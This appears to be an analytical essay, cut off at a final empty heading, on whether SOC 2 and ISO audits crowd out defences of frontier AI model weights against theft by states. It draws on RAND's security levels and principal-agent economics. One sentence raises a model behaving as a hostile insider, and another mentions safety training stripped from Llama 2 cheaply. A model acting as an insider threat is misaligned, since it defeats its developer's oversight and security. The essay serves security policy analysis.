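# Do Compliance Audits Crowd Out Security Against Catastrophic AI Risks?

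## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Businesses and governments that buy access to AI models want some assurance that the seller will keep their data safe. They can rarely inspect the seller's systems themselves, so they ask for a compliance audit, in which an outsider checks that the company meets a written list of security requirements. Two such audits are standard in the software industry. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a company that satisfies an outside auditor receives a certificate. Some customers demand more assurance than others. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) found that enterprise and government buyers tend to be more averse to risk, while consumers may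 know little about the product and some of the risk may fall on other people.

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risks fear that compliance audits do harm. They think companies come to treat passing an audit as adequate security, and so never build the defences that would stop a hostile state from stealing a dangerous model.

A hypothetical case illustrates the worry. A developer has a SOC 2 report with no exceptions and a current ISO 27001 certificate. Its staff use two-factor authentication, it encrypts customer data, and somebody reviews the access logs. Then a foreign intelligence service decides to steal the company's best model. The service has a stock of software flaws that no vendor knows about, gets one of its own people hired as an engineer, and compromises a firm that supplies the company with code. Some months later it has a copy of the model, even though nobody lied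 to the auditor and the auditor made no mistake.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a gap of this kind in its published policy. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, pointed out that the company's security standard at the time made an exception for some insiders. The exception also matters for defending against outsiders, since many attackers can hack an insider. Anthropic left protection against theft by states to a later standard, which it had not yet written.

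In the imaginary case, the intelligence service copied the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why they are worth stealing. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and it also took data and expertise that a rival would have to assemble for itself. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, and RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief can also remove the developer's safeguards. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team, said in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that his research group had stripped the safety training out of the Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars.

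Besides theft, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, added the dangers of sabotage of a model or its training data and the possibility that the model itself behaves like a hostile insider. Catastrophe-specific measures are security measures whose main purpose is to prevent very large harm to outsiders from events like these. A locked server room protects the public a little, but it isn't catastrophe-specific, because a company would build it just to protect its trade secrets.

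### RAND's five security levels

Measuring how far a clean audit falls short requires a scale, and people in this field use RAND's. RAND researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights and scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They then placed each defence in the lowest security level at which the matching attack becomes feasible for that level's attacker, and made further adjustments on the experts' advice. The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3.

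| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Some of what RAND's benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Weights on servers only, encryption keys in a managed system, external reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
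| SL4 | Most standard operations of leading state groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Eight of the 38 attacks were rated likely infeasible for everyone up to crime syndicates and insiders, but feasible for states. A company that plans for ordinary crime has no reason of its own to defend against those eight. If companies lack catastrophe-specific measures, the gaps are probably in defenses against these attacks.

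The scale is limited as evidence. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A company's lack of SL5 that year is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that audits got in the way, because a company with no audits could not have reached it either. The levels also cover only theft of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later built a parallel scale for the ideas behind a model, which can leak in one short conversation. Assessing protection against sabotage or misbehaving models would require something different from either scale.

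Higher security levels also include audited work. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes the measures of NIST SP 800-171, a US government catalogue of security requirements, and SL4 includes compliance with the strictest tier of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that good security foundations matter at every level. A company would have to do some of the work it does for auditors anyway to reach SL5. But RAND also saw a danger that an "overly prescriptive framework" may draw attention away from what an organisation needs and towards a list somebody else wrote.

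### Three versions of the claim, and a rival

People who say that compliance crowds out catastrophe-specific security may mean quite different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

In its simplest form, the claim is that audited work takes money and staff that would otherwise go to security measures aimed specifically at catastrophic risks. The pool of staff is certainly small. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, an online essay about where such work is most needed, estimated that about 120 people had significantly advanced the field with extreme risks in mind, equal to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. If a developer employs three of them and two spend the spring collecting evidence for an auditor, that is a real loss. But the argument also assumes that the same people must do both jobs and that the budget is more or less fixed. The first assumption is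 doubtful where a company can hire compliance staff who would never have designed an isolated network. The budget may also grow, because passing an audit wins customers, whose money can pay for more engineers.

A ceiling effect occurs when an organisation stops improving its security at the level the audit requires, because managers take the pass as proof that they have done enough. This can happen without any shortage of resources. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) report a similar complaint from a security expert in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of how other US industries enforce security rules. The expert's concern is that organisations under rigid standards may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume that completing the steps has made them secure. Doubling the security budget would cure diversion but do little about a ceiling effect,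 since managers would see no need to spend the extra money.

The remaining version of the claim is that the credibility a security team earns through audits does not transfer beyond them. Suppose a team earns its standing by getting the company through audits, which helps it win large contracts. Executives learn to listen to the team on audits, but it has too little influence to persuade them to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen, which would slow research. *AI Safety Needs Startups* is more hopeful, arguing that people concerned with safety need to be present where companies use the technology, and that selling something customers want teaches them what matters in an industry. The essay is about startups, not auditors, but compliance work is one obvious way to gain such a presence.

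A much simpler alternative to all three is the missing-buyer account, which holds that catastrophe-specific measures are missing because nobody pays for them, and that nobody would pay for them even if there were no audits. The economic problem is similar to pollution. Mitch and colleagues note that when a breach would hurt the public more than the firm, the firm may lack the incentive to invest enough to prevent it. Ladish applied this point to the security levels. He argued that companies want to protect valuable property, which might get them to SL3 and a few of them to SL4. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, so a company that paid for it would fall behind competitors that did not. The argument still holds if the true share is much lower.

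Security specialists have proposed two remedies that fit this account, and neither involves lighter audits. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, suggested that governments could offer cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach the higher levels. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort.

If audits crowd out better security, trimming them should help. If the missing-buyer account is right, trimming them frees money that a company will probably spend on its next model, and a tougher mandatory standard might be the cure. The founders of the industry regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied set up compliance rules to raise investment because they thought market forces were too weak to produce adequate security. A common standard can also reassure a firm that its competitors bear the same cost. The missing-buyer account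 can be true even if audits also divert a modest amount of resources from better security, in which case the question is how much each explains.

### Why an insufficient audit is not yet a harmful one

An audit crowds out security if the company would have been more secure without it. In much of the writing on this subject, the argument for this is that the audit would not have stopped an attack. That does not show crowding out, because a company's security can fall short of what it needs even if the audit improved it.

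Suppose a developer needs forty engineers to hold off a state and has only four on the job, although all its certificates are in order. It is 36 engineers short, whether or not the audits crowded anything out. To know whether they did, we would need to know how many engineers would have been on the job if the company had never sought an audit, which nobody can observe directly. If there would have been ten, the audits reduced the number by six. If there would have been four, the audits made no difference. If there would have been one, the audits added three engineers, perhaps because enterprise customers paid for them.

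This is why comparing standards with threats, though useful, cannot settle the question. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, for instance, examines where the assumptions behind SOC 2, ISO 27001 and several government frameworks fail in an AI data centre. Such an analysis can show that a company needs more than its certificates, but not what the company would have built without them.

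### What one would expect to see

Since nobody can rerun a company's history without its audits, the evidence has to come from patterns that differ between the accounts.

| Account | Budgets | Timing | Reasons managers give | After certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Audit spending rises while catastrophe-specific spending falls, or grows more slowly than at similar firms without audits | Projects slip in the months before an audit | No staff to spare; the audit deadline came first | Postponed work resumes, unless renewals absorb the same people |
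| Ceiling effect | Security spending flattens although money is available | Progress slows once the company has passed | The company is compliant, so it is secure | Improvement stops until the requirements rise |
| Credibility | The compliance budget grows; the same team's other requests fail | Refusals begin where a request leaves the audit list | Such matters lie outside the team's remit | The team keeps its say on audits and gains none elsewhere |
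| Missing buyer | Catastrophe-specific spending is low with or without audits | Changes follow a law, a contract or a subsidy | Too costly; no customer asks; competitors do not do it | Nothing much changes |

Timing is the best way to tell diversion from a ceiling effect, because diversion does its damage before the audit and a ceiling effect does it afterward. The credibility claim gains support if executives refuse a proposal from the head of compliance but accept the same proposal from a researcher with no audit background. If they refuse it from both, cost is the more likely explanation.

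A cluster of companies exactly at the audited level is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it seems. Some may have stopped there on the way up, but for others the audit may have been a floor, because they were well below that level until a customer insisted on a certificate. Telling the two groups apart requires knowing what the companies were doing or planning beforehand. A change in the requirements also helps, because companies that had settled at the old level should climb to the new one and stop again. Even that shows only that the requirement determines how far they go. Showing that it holds them back requires evidence that they planned to go further.

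The reasons people give deserve the least weight. A manager who could not get money for isolated storage may find it easier to blame the audit workload than the board's refusal to pay. A security chief who dislikes audits has a motive to overstate what they displace. Budgets are harder to distort, but they can be difficult to interpret because a single item can serve both compliance and security. Multifactor authentication, for example, is part of SL1 and also something an auditor may check. Comparisons between companies also have a selection problem, because those that seek certificates early probably have more enterprise customers and more money than those that do not.

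There are also so few public data on how well regulated organisations perform that Mitch and colleagues could not draw firm conclusions about which regimes produce the best security. Without such data, the most persuasive single case for crowding out would be a developer that had the plans and money for SL4 storage but shelved the project to prepare for an audit. Equally persuasive evidence against crowding out would be a developer that built the storage with profits from contracts it had won because of its SOC 2 report.

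## Theory: when rewarding audited work reduces other work

Offered the same reward, one of those imaginary developers shelved its secure storage to prepare for an audit, and the other built it with money the audit had brought in. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of how this can happen. Its main example is a proposal to pay American teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking, so they preferred a flat salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics can be right even if the measure is good and people respond strongly to money, because a reward for one task also draws attention away from others.

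For an AI developer, the audit list is like the test, and catastrophe-specific measures are like creative thinking. Somebody may care about these measures, but no customer pays for each additional one.

### A model with two kinds of security work

Let a be the effort a developer puts into audited work and b the effort it puts into catastrophe-specific work. Customers pay p for each unit of a, through contracts that require an audit. The developer also gains s from each unit of b, perhaps because it protects trade secrets or because its engineers believe in the work. It chooses a and b to make this as large as possible:

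p·a + s·b − [(a² + b²)/2 + γab]

The part in square brackets is the cost. Because of the squared terms, each extra unit of work costs more than the last. γ (gamma) is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how the two kinds of work affect each other's cost. If it is positive, doing more of one makes the other cost more, as when the same three engineers have to do both, and if it is negative, doing more of one makes the other cost less, as when a log built for the auditor also helps to catch a spy.

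At the best choice, one more unit of either kind of work brings in exactly what it costs. For audited work that means p = a + γb, and for catastrophe-specific work it means s = b + γa. Putting a = p − γb into the second equation gives s = γp + (1 − γ²)b, and so

b = (s − γp)/(1 − γ²)

as long as both efforts are positive. If the equations give a negative effort for one task, the developer does none of it and chooses the other on its own. With no audited work, for example, b is simply s.

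Since 1 − γ² is always positive, the sign of γ determines whether a larger audit reward lowers or raises b. The table gives b for a few values.

| Audit reward p | s = 1, tasks compete (γ = 0.5) | s = 1, tasks support each other (γ = −0.5) | s = 0, tasks compete (γ = 0.5) | s = 0, tasks support each other (γ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.67 | 0 | 1.33 |

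When s = 1 and the tasks compete, a developer with no audit reward (p = 0) does no audited work and one unit of catastrophe-specific work (b = 1). Rewards up to p = 0.5 change nothing because they are too small to make audited work worthwhile. Each further unit of p reduces b by two-thirds of a unit, until b reaches zero at p = 2. When the tasks support each other, the same rewards double b. The units are arbitrary, so only the directions of these effects and the turning points apply to a real company.

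The columns with s = 0 represent the missing-buyer account, in which the developer gains nothing directly from catastrophe-specific work. If the tasks compete, b is zero at every level of reward, so the audit has nothing to crowd out. An observer who sees that such a company has impressive certificates but no defences against a state may well blame the audits, even though they didn't cause the gap. If the tasks support each other, the developer does some catastrophe-specific work because it makes the audited work easier. Real examples are probably uncommon. One might be keeping the model weights on a handful of servers, which leaves fewer machines for the auditor to examine.

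Holmstrom and Milgrom spent much of their paper on the harshest case, in which attention is a single pool and the cost depends only on the total. Here γ = 1 and the formula for b no longer applies. The developer does only the task with the higher reward, so catastrophe-specific work stops once p exceeds s. They used this case to explain why homeowners rarely offer remodelling contractors a bonus for finishing on time, although delays can be very disruptive. A bonus would draw the builder's attention away from courtesy and careful detail, which the homeowner can't measure. Commercial construction contracts often do reward punctuality, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to commercial buyers' ability to specify and monitor quality as well. By the same logic, a strong reward for audited security would be safer if protection against catastrophes could also be measured.

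### How large the reward should be, and who sets it

An employer who cares about both tasks can allow for these side effects. In the notation above, and assuming a perfectly accurate measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward is

p = B₁ − γB₂

where B₁ is the value of one more unit of audited work and B₂ the value of one more unit of catastrophe-specific work. Suppose B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 3. If γ is 0.5, the formula gives −0.5, and with s = 1 any reward large enough to produce audited work does more harm than good. If γ is −0.5, it gives 2.5, so audited work deserves a much larger reward than its own value would justify. Errors in the measure shrink the best reward, because they expose the person doing the work to risk.

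In the market for AI models, however, the people who set p have little reason to make this calculation. A school that values creative thinking will hesitate before paying for test scores. But a bank that buys access to a model wants its own data kept safe, while most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people outside the bank. The bank will demand the same audit whether γ is positive or negative. It therefore won't lower p when the tasks compete, as Holmstrom and Milgrom expect a sensible employer to do, or raise p when they support each other.

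Another remedy is to divide up the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with stronger incentives, and the rest to another. A developer could likewise set up a compliance team with audit targets and a separate team without them to protect the weights. That should help if the two kinds of work compete for the same engineers' attention, but it does nothing if they compete for a budget, because the executives who divide the money still know which team brings in contracts.

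### What a pass/fail badge changes

So far, each extra unit of audited work has earned the developer a little more. But a company either has a certificate or it doesn't. A SOC 2 report contains more detail, but a buyer who only asks whether the company has one is treating it like a certificate.

Suppose a badge requires two units of audited work. The cost is still a²/2, and for simplicity this example leaves out catastrophe-specific work. A weak firm gains 1 from each unit even without the badge, mostly by avoiding break-ins, so without the badge it does one unit, for a net gain of 0.5. Two units would bring in 2 and cost 2, for a net gain of zero, so the firm will do the second unit if the badge is worth more than 0.5 in new business. A firm that gains nothing from security itself will do two units only if the badge is worth more than 2. Badges can thus pull weak firms up to the threshold,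 though perhaps not the very weakest.

A strong firm starts at three units. It has the same private gain of 1 per unit, and its customers inspect its systems closely and pay another 2 for each unit they find. Once the badge is introduced, customers stop inspecting because checking a badge is much cheaper, and they no longer pay for units above the threshold. The firm then has no reason to exceed the threshold, so it drops to two units.

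The two firms' average security is the same as before, but the risk may have changed a great deal. If the strong firm holds the dangerous model, the public has lost protection where it mattered most. However, the strong firm's security falls only if buyers can no longer tell the two firms apart. A strong firm whose largest customers keep sending their own engineers to inspect it has no reason to cut its security, and a badge with several grades would also preserve some of the reward for being stronger.

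When the model includes catastrophe-specific work b again, a firm that does exactly the required amount T of audited work chooses b = s − γT, as long as that is positive. With s = 1 and γ = 0.5, a list that takes one unit of work leaves b at 0.5, and a list that takes two units leaves it at zero. The value of the badge affects whether a firm qualifies, but it doesn't appear in this formula. Once a firm has decided to qualify, doubling the badge's value therefore diverts no additional work, while making the list longer does. People who worry about diversion should thus pay more attention to the length of audit lists than to how much customers want the badge.

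The ceiling effect works through s. Managers who take the badge as proof of security see less value in doing more, so b falls even if the two kinds of work don't compete.

### Audits as symbols

Many sociologists who study organisations question the economic model's assumption that audited work is real work. Researchers kept finding that everyday work in modern organisations had only a loose connection to their elaborate departments, policies and procedures. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt the structures that society regards as proper, which brings them trust and resources whether or not the structures make them more efficient. A company puts up No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces the ban. It hires economists to reassure investors, though nobody may read or believe their analyses. If a plan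 fails, the managers can cite those analyses to show that they followed prudent procedures.

Rules that organisations adopt to win approval often fit the work badly. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations cope by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while letting staff do the job in whatever way seems practical. Close inspection would expose the gap between the formal structure and the actual work, so organisations make inspection ceremonial. Accrediting agencies, boards and governments tend to go along with this and accept credentials at face value, because that is more stable and predictable for them than real inspection.

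Meyer and Rowan expected this most where outsiders find the results hard to judge. Protection against an intelligence service is an extreme example, because a company robbed without a trace looks the same as one that was never robbed.

A company can also faithfully follow policies that don't advance their goal. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this a gap between means and ends, and argued that it had become more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. They said its effects include ever more complex internal structures, constant reform, and the diversion of resources from core goals. Researchers have since applied the idea to corporate social responsibility. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for research on how companies' programmes affect society and the environment, not only on whether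 companies carry them out.

These two gaps have nearly opposite implications for crowding out. A company that fakes its quarterly access reviews spends an afternoon on paperwork, and its engineers remain free to work on something else. The harm comes from false reassurance. A company that does every review conscientiously, but for office systems that never touch the model weights, has honest records but loses its engineers' time. Diversion is therefore worst at companies that take a badly aimed audit seriously. Critics who call audits a sham and critics who call them a burden can't both be entirely right about the same audit at the same company.

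In *The Audit Society* (1999), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued that the demands people place on audits fit poorly with what audits can do, and that audits often harm the organisations they check by imposing their own values. Bromley, Hwang and Powell's *Decoupling revisited* (2012) drew on Power's earlier work to show that decoupling can happen even when organisations really carry out audits, because they often place the work in separate units only loosely connected to their main purpose. Power regarded the creation of such units as a first sign of decoupling. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis recommends a separate compliance team. Such a team can protect engineers' time, but it can also leave the people who deal with auditors knowing little about how the model weights are stored.

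Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how courts treat such symbols. American civil-rights law banned employers from discriminating but was vague about how to comply. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and judges increasingly treated these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Meyer and Rowan had already noted that courts' ideas of negligence help determine what an organisation must have, and that powerful companies try to get their own practices written into public rules. A court could likewise accept an ISO 27001 certificate as proof of reasonable care after a theft from an AI company. Security work beyond what the certificate requires would then save the company less in damages, which would lower s in the model.

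However, regulators and customers may not be fooled. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* argues that policymakers often promote rituals while silently expecting everyone to understand that ceremonial adoption is enough. This challenges the usual assumption that policymakers believe in the practices they promote. If an AI company and its customers both understand that adoption is ceremonial, a ceiling effect is less likely because no one takes the badge as proof of safety, but the badge also won't give the security team much authority.

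### Does credibility carry over?

That last point bears on the claim that credibility earned through audits doesn't transfer to other security work. Meyer and Rowan wrote that a unit's power within an organisation rises with its performance on ceremonial measures, which counts against the claim because it suggests that a team with a good audit record will be listened to. But they also wrote that organisations with unusual structures lack an accepted way to justify them and are more vulnerable to accusations of being irrational or unnecessary, which supports the claim.

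A security chief can cite the auditor's list to justify an access review, but not to justify letting fewer people access the model weights. Her good record may get her a meeting about reducing access, but it doesn't address researchers' objections.

The credibility version of crowding out assumes that the security chief would have had more influence without the audits. If she would have had none either way, the credibility she earned from audits failed to carry over, but the audits crowded nothing out. Without them, she might have earned influence by spending the same year staging mock thefts of the weights and showing the board the results. Or the audits might have led executives to see her as the person who handles certificates and to stop thinking of her as someone who understands spies. Meyer and Rowan's theory makes the second possibility plausible because it treats labels as powerful,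 but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### The case that audits help

Someone who thinks audits improve catastrophe-specific security can use the same algebra with a negative γ. For example, to notice that one of its own engineers is copying the weights, a company has to know which accounts the engineer holds, which machines store the weights, and what each account did on those machines. It also needs somebody to review the records. A company that has prepared honestly for an audit should already have much of this, at least for the systems the audit covered. Without it, the people hired to catch spies might spend their first year compiling lists of accounts.

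Foundations affect the value of advanced defences as well as their cost. Isolated storage protects little if a former employee's password still opens it, and a state that can get in with a stolen password doesn't need to use up a secret software flaw. In the model, audited work would then raise s, and b could increase even if the two kinds of work competed somewhat for staff.

Audits also give security staff leverage over budgets. Suppose a security chief has asked for better logging three years in a row, and each time the money has gone to research. Then a large customer refuses to sign without a SOC 2 report. Because the sale now depends on better logging, she gets it, along with two new engineers who stay on after the audit. Meyer and Rowan described a similar effect: when an organisation lacks the structures that outsiders expect, its internal dissidents become stronger. They also noted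 that people who commit themselves to a ceremonial structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things function, so an audit that begins as a formality can still lead to real security work.

In an article in The Independent accompanying his pamphlet *The Audit Explosion*, even Power wrote that society needs audits, often very demanding ones, because there are strong tendencies towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight. He complained that Britain had extended a narrow kind of audit too far and let it displace other kinds of accountability.

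The argument from shared foundations is strongest near the bottom of RAND's scale. Good logs help an insider-threat programme at SL3, but they help much less with vetting investors or with hardware that limits how fast data can leave a building. To build a completely isolated network, the company may have to replace some of the systems it prepared for its auditor. So γ could be negative for a company's first steps beyond the audit and close to zero, or positive, for the steps that would stop a state attacker. Averaging γ over all security measures would hide this difference.

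### The facts that decide the sign

Staffing matters most in the short run. A company can't hire and train anyone in the weeks before an audit, so if the same people do both kinds of work, γ is almost certainly positive. Over several years the company can recruit, and the logs and access controls it built for the auditor remain in use. The same audit could therefore delay one catastrophe-specific project and make the next one cheaper. A study of the weeks before the audit would tend to find harm, while a study of the following five years might find a benefit, and both could be correct.

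A company could check the amount of overlap by marking which of its planned catastrophe-specific measures depend on work an auditor already requires. If most of them do, the audit is probably helping. If the measures are mainly isolated networks and special hardware, the audit contributes little, and its effect depends on whether it takes people away from that work.

This matters little if no such list exists. Crowding out requires that s was above zero before the audit. Evidence of that would be a dated plan, a budget line, or an engineer assigned to protect the weights. If a company had none of these before its first audit, the audit could at most have kept it from starting such work later.

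For companies already above the audited level, the reward for extra security depends mainly on their largest customers. A customer that reads the whole report, asks about the systems it left out and pays more for good answers rewards that security. If the purchasing department only confirms that a certificate exists, the company earns nothing from that customer for exceeding the audited level.

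## What commercial security audits test and what they leave out

A customer who reads a full SOC 2 report learns a good deal about one system that the seller chose for the audit. How much the customer learns about the security of the model weights depends on choices the seller made before the audit.

### A SOC 2 examination, step by step

Suppose a developer sells access to its models over the internet, and a bank asks it for a SOC 2 report. The developer's management first chooses which system the report will cover. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a guide on the US Department of Labor's website, explains that a SOC 2 examination generally covers the systems that provide a service, while a different examination covers a whole organisation. The developer would naturally choose the servers that answer customers' requests. It could leave out the cluster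 training its next model, since no customer uses that model yet, even though a thief might prefer to target that cluster.

Management also decides whether its description covers suppliers' controls. A developer that rents its servers, for example, can include the cloud company's controls or leave them out. If they are left out, a bank that wants to know who can enter the data centre may have to ask for the cloud company's own report.

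The company next chooses which subjects the report will cover. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) offers five: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) lists 33 criteria for security. Seventeen come from a general framework for internal control and cover topics such as the board's independence, reporting lines and risk assessment. The other sixteen cover access, monitoring, changes to systems, suppliers and recovery. The confidentiality category suits model weights well because it mentions trade secrets and intellectual property. A company can leave that category out, though the security category still includes protection against theft of information.

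Management then selects the controls, the specific things the company does to meet each criterion. The criteria are broad. One is that the company uses software and system designs that restrict access to protected information. Under it, AICPA lists "points of focus", such as separating parts of the network and protecting encryption keys. These are suggestions, and AICPA doesn't require anyone to assess whether a company has addressed each one. *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a guide from the accounting firm Baker Tilly, says the company and its auditor should judge whether the controls materially meet the criteria.

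AICPA revised the suggestions in 2022 but left the criteria themselves unchanged, as Colby notes in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023). It has since proposed new criteria, which would apply from the end of 2027 at the earliest, according to the compliance-software company Secureframe. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, by the accounting firm Wolf & Company, describes the 2022 additions as new control requirements, including a full inventory of hardware and prompt patching. These additions are still formally optional, but a company may find them hard to refuse if its auditor expects them. The list of requirements in practice is therefore probably somewhat longer than the official one, and it may differ between auditors.

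In a Type 1 examination, an accountant judges whether the controls are suitably designed as of a given date. In a Type 2 examination, she also tests whether they worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months. For example, a company may require managers to review everyone's access each quarter. For Type 1, the accountant reads the procedure and judges whether it would catch people who no longer need access. For Type 2, she also asks for records of the reviews, picks some employees who left during the period, and checks when the company closed their accounts.

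The Type 2 report contains management's description of the system, management's written assertion that the controls worked, the accountant's opinion, and a list of the accountant's tests with their results. The opinion addresses whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met its service commitments and system requirements. The report's intended readers are people who know the system well enough to understand the report, such as customers, business partners and some regulators. They don't include people who never did business with the developer but might be harmed by a stolen model.

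Even the intended readers of an audit report can miss a lot. After a whistleblower accused the start-up Delve of fabricating audit reports (Delve disputes parts of this), a legal commentary on Mondaq advised customers to ask which systems a report leaves out, how old the testing is, and what has changed since. The last question matters particularly for AI companies because they build quickly, and a report on January to June doesn't cover a data centre that opened in August.

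### ISO 27001 and ISO 42001

An ISO 27001 certificate covers a company's information security management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to find and deal with risks. The company first defines the scope, which may be the whole business or a single product.

The company then assesses the risks using a repeatable method, as the standard requires. The method must include criteria for how much risk is acceptable, and the company writes those criteria. It lists the ways information within the scope could leak, change without permission or become unavailable. It estimates how likely each one is and how bad the consequences would be, and names an owner for each risk.

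The company decides what to do about each risk above the acceptable level and records who will do it in a treatment plan. It may choose controls from any source, but must compare them with Annex A, a catalogue at the back of the standard, to make sure it hasn't overlooked anything. The 2022 edition has 93 controls: 37 organisational, 8 concerning people, 14 physical and 34 technological. In a statement of applicability, the company lists the controls it needs, states whether each is in place, and explains why it left out any from Annex A. The risk owners then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

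An outside certification body audits all this in two stages. Its auditors first read the documents to see whether the company is ready, then interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what it wrote down. The company must correct any serious failure before it can receive the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller surveillance audits at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal.

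ISO 27001 also requires continual improvement of the management system, but this doesn't rule out a ceiling effect. A company that shows no improvement should have trouble at its next surveillance audit, but a developer can satisfy the auditor year after year by closing old accounts faster and training more staff, without moving towards a defence against foreign intelligence services.

ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to the development and use of AI. It has a scope, risk assessment, statement of applicability and certification audits, and an annex of 38 controls covering areas such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Its most relevant addition is an impact assessment, absent from ISO 27001, in which the company considers how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. A certified developer has therefore at least had to consider how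 its products might hurt outsiders. However, ISO 42001 doesn't set a level of protection for model weights, and a company could carefully assess bias in its chatbot without considering what a thief would do with the model.

### Who decides which risks count

Many of the SOC 2 criteria include the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". AICPA gives the example of the criterion on physical access, under which a company restricts entry to data centres and other sensitive places to meet its objectives. In a SOC 2 examination, "objectives" usually means the company's commitments to customers and its system requirements, so the accountant judges physical security at the data centre against those commitments and requirements.

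A foreign state could steal a model by copying its weights, without interrupting the service or taking any customer's data, and the bank's contract may contain nothing about the weights. The theft would be a disaster for the company and possibly for the public, but the company may not have broken any commitment to a customer. AICPA also suggests assessing risk by how critical an asset is to meeting the company's objectives and how a threat would affect those objectives, so harm to strangers counts only if the company has made preventing it an objective.

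Management also decides how much risk to take. The criteria require controls that bring risks down to "acceptable levels", and the suggestions allow a company to accept, avoid, reduce or share a risk. They mention insurance as one way to reduce a financial loss. ISO 27001 gives management similar freedom. A developer could list theft by a state in its risk register, rate it unlikely, and have the risk owner sign to accept it. An auditor might challenge a rating that looks absurd, but few auditors know enough about intelligence services to dispute it. If the register left out the threat, a good auditor might ask why, but the standard doesn't require her to.

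Since a 2024 amendment, ISO 27001 has required every certified organisation to consider whether climate change is relevant to its management system. The amendment probably led few companies to rebuild their networks, but it shows that a short addition to the standard can force companies to at least address a subject. ISO 27001 has no similar requirement for AI developers to consider threats from hostile states.

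A developer's promises and the laws that apply to it can also bring such threats into a SOC 2 examination. The AICPA counts some public statements as commitments if management makes them to customers about how a system performs. A developer that promised its customers to protect its weights from theft by states would have a hard time keeping that promise out of the examination. It is less clear whether a general safety policy addressed to the public would count. System requirements include those needed to satisfy relevant laws and industry guidelines, so a law on protecting weights could change what the accountant examines even if the criteria stayed the same.

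AICPA also has a broader examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, which generally covers the whole organisation. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, management can't exclude controls run by suppliers, and the report is suitable for general readers. That would deal with several of the omissions above, but management still sets the objectives. AICPA's examples are a telephone company, which may want to keep critical infrastructure running, and a dating site, which will probably care most about its members' privacy. An AI developer would have to decide for itself to include keeping its model weights from a foreign state.

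This freedom is sensible because the same standards have to work for both an appointment-booking service and a frontier developer, and requiring the booking service to prepare for foreign spies would waste its money. It also allows a developer to go much further than its peers, for example by naming an isolated network as one of its controls and asking the accountant to test it. Neither standard prevents a company from exceeding the minimum, so if audits do limit how much security companies adopt, the cause is how managers and customers treat a pass.

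### Where the standards' assumptions fail in a training data centre

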